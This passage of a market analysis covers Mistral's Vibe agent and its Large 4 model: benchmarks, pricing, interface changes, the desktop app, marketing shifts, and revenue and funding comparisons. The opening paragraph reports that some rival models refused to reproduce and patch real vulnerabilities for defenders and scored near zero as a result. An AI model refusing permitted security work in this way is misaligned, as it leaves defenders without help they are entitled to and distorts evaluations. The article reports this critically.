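Large 4 has a more practical advantage in cybersecurity. Defenders often need to reproduce an attack to prove a flaw is real, and some American models refuse to help. Mistral reported in October that the preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Maier therefore thinks the result partly measures refusal policy rather than skill. Still, a security team that keeps running into refusals could find Large 4 more useful than a more capable model.

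Mistral overstates the lead, though. Stock, its vice president of science, told Fortune that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But a chart in Mistral's release post shows Large 4 scoring 51% on Artificial Analysis's overall Cyber Index, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

#### What this means for a buyer

Vibe Team costs almost the same as ChatGPT Business and Claude Team, so its price doesn't make up for a weaker model. The models are probably not good enough at difficult programming to justify choosing Vibe on quality and price alone. Pro is easier to justify, because it costs a quarter less than its rivals and many subscribers mostly ask for summaries, drafts and research. Large 4 is also much better than Medium 3.5, so early reviews may underrate what Vibe can do now if the customer's plan and settings use Large 4.

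### The end of the Chat tab

Since launch, Mistral has simplified the office side of Vibe. Users originally had to choose between Chat for quick questions and Work for longer tasks. On 22 September, Mistral began combining them into one interface with a switch between "fast" and "think", according to its product documentation, *Vibe*. The "fast" setting gives quick conversational answers, while "think" starts an agent that works more slowly.

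Users keep their plan, history and settings. Mistral moved Free, Pro and Team accounts first. Enterprise administrators have a six-month window in which they can switch immediately or choose a later date, so some large companies may still have the separate Chat tab in early 2027.

The change also affects companies that built custom assistants with the Agents feature. Mistral tells them to use skills instead, so an administrator should check which assistants employees rely on before choosing a migration date.

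This fits Mistral's original plan for Vibe better than the launch version did. An employee who starts with a simple question can now move on to a longer task without knowing in advance which part of the product to open.

### Vibe Desktop

In November 2026, Mistral released Vibe Desktop for macOS and Windows and said a Linux version would follow. Cornelißen describes it as a counterpart to OpenAI's Codex app and Claude Desktop. The app combines local sessions, which can use the files, commands and other software on the developer's computer, with cloud sessions, which Mistral had previously offered separately.

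The app can also run several tasks on the same repository at once. It gives each one a separate working folder, so one agent can fix a bug while another adds a feature, without either overwriting the other's files. Developers still have to combine the results. They can review changes and pull requests in the app.

Cornelißen concludes that Vibe now matches Codex and Claude in features but not in model quality. He recommends that teams wanting a European coding agent test it. His site has a sister publication about digital sovereignty, so he is writing partly for readers who already care about a supplier's location. He couldn't find out from Mistral's documentation or product page which plan the app requires.

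The desktop app adds something that was missing for developers but does little for office staff. Mistral's documentation lists the app only under Code and describes Work as the experience in the web and mobile apps.

### Is Mistral retreating from office work?

Mistral's description of Vibe has changed a lot in six months:

| Date | Where | How Mistral described Vibe |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Launch post | An agent that catches up on email and calendars, does research, drafts documents and also writes code |
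| September 2026 | Website menu | "AI agent for long-horizon work", with a separate entry for coding |
| December 2026 | Product page | "The coding agent for chonky codebases" |

The December page also uses a programmer's problem as its example of a conversation outside Code Mode. A user asks how testers stole login credentials from a company's document-preview service. The agent explains the likely attack, tells the user how to confirm it in the logs, and offers to fix the program in a coding session. A sales or finance manager would learn little from this example about what Vibe could do for them.

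But Mistral still sells Vibe for office work. Directly under the headline, Mistral calls Vibe an agent for long tasks that is "fluent in your knowledge and tools". The page has a Work tab with apps and scheduled tasks, and the "Try Vibe now" button opens Work, not Code. Mistral's documentation still presents Vibe as one agent for productivity and coding. Since the September merger, every ordinary conversation starts in Work, which suggests that Mistral doesn't plan to abandon it.

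The "chonky codebases" headline may also be temporary, because it is probably part of the campaign for Large 4, which Mistral nicknamed "le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat. Mistral reports its best results in coding and security, and it had just released a desktop app for developers.

Mistral also has good commercial reasons to concentrate on programmers. Microsoft and Google have an advantage in office software because they own the applications where people write documents and read email. Mistral doesn't have to overcome that advantage in a code repository. Developers use far more tokens than most office workers, so they are more likely to pay for extra usage. Mistral hasn't explained the new headline, so these motives are plausible but unconfirmed.

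Mistral appears to be changing what it advertises rather than withdrawing from office work. Companies that already use Work Mode have little reason to expect it to disappear soon, but its office features may improve more slowly than the coding features. Mistral claimed in October that Large 4 was the best open model for finance and law, so the same model may still help office users. They would benefit more if Mistral also improved the links to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, where TechRadar found Vibe furthest behind.

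### Revenue and users

Mistral doesn't appear to have published how many people use Vibe or how many seats it has sold. Its September funding announcement mentions more than 125 large corporate customers, but they may use Mistral's models, computing capacity or consulting instead of Vibe. In May, Patience said that how much large companies use Work Mode was one of the figures to watch, and without that figure outsiders can't tell whether the rebrand succeeded.

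Mistral as a whole is growing quickly. Mensch said in Davos on 22 January that revenue should exceed €1 billion in 2026 (Le Monde and AFP, 2026, *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026*).

Citing Mensch's interview with the Financial Times, Sharecast News (2026) reported in February that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Annualised revenue projects the revenue from a recent short period, often a month, over a full year, so when a company is growing it is higher than actual revenue over the past 12 months.

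By September, Mensch was saying that Mistral was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year and expected to beat that figure if current trends continued, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). This target is lower than January's because a dollar is worth less than a euro, and because a company can reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in December without having earned that much during the year.

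If annualised revenue rose steadily from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, Mistral would earn roughly $700 million in 2026, or about €600 million. That would be three times the €200 million of 2025 but well short of €1 billion. Mistral could get closer if growth sped up late in the year or if it had substantial income it doesn't count as recurring. February's $400 million is the latest reported figure that wasn't a forecast.

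Mensch also said that growth was strongest in Asia and North America. This suggests that Mistral's appeal isn't limited to Europeans who want a European supplier, although his statement again wasn't specific to Vibe.

OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than Mistral. Patience put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At the rate Patience expected for the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take about ten days to earn the revenue Mistral originally targeted for the whole year.

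The difference in funding is just as large. The French Tech Journal reported that by September, Anthropic had raised around $100 billion in 2026, about 30 times Mistral's record €3 billion round. Mensch told the Financial Times that the new money would give Mistral about as much computing power as the leading Chinese laboratories have. With that, Mistral can reasonably aim to catch up with the best open models, but catching up with Claude or ChatGPT would be harder.
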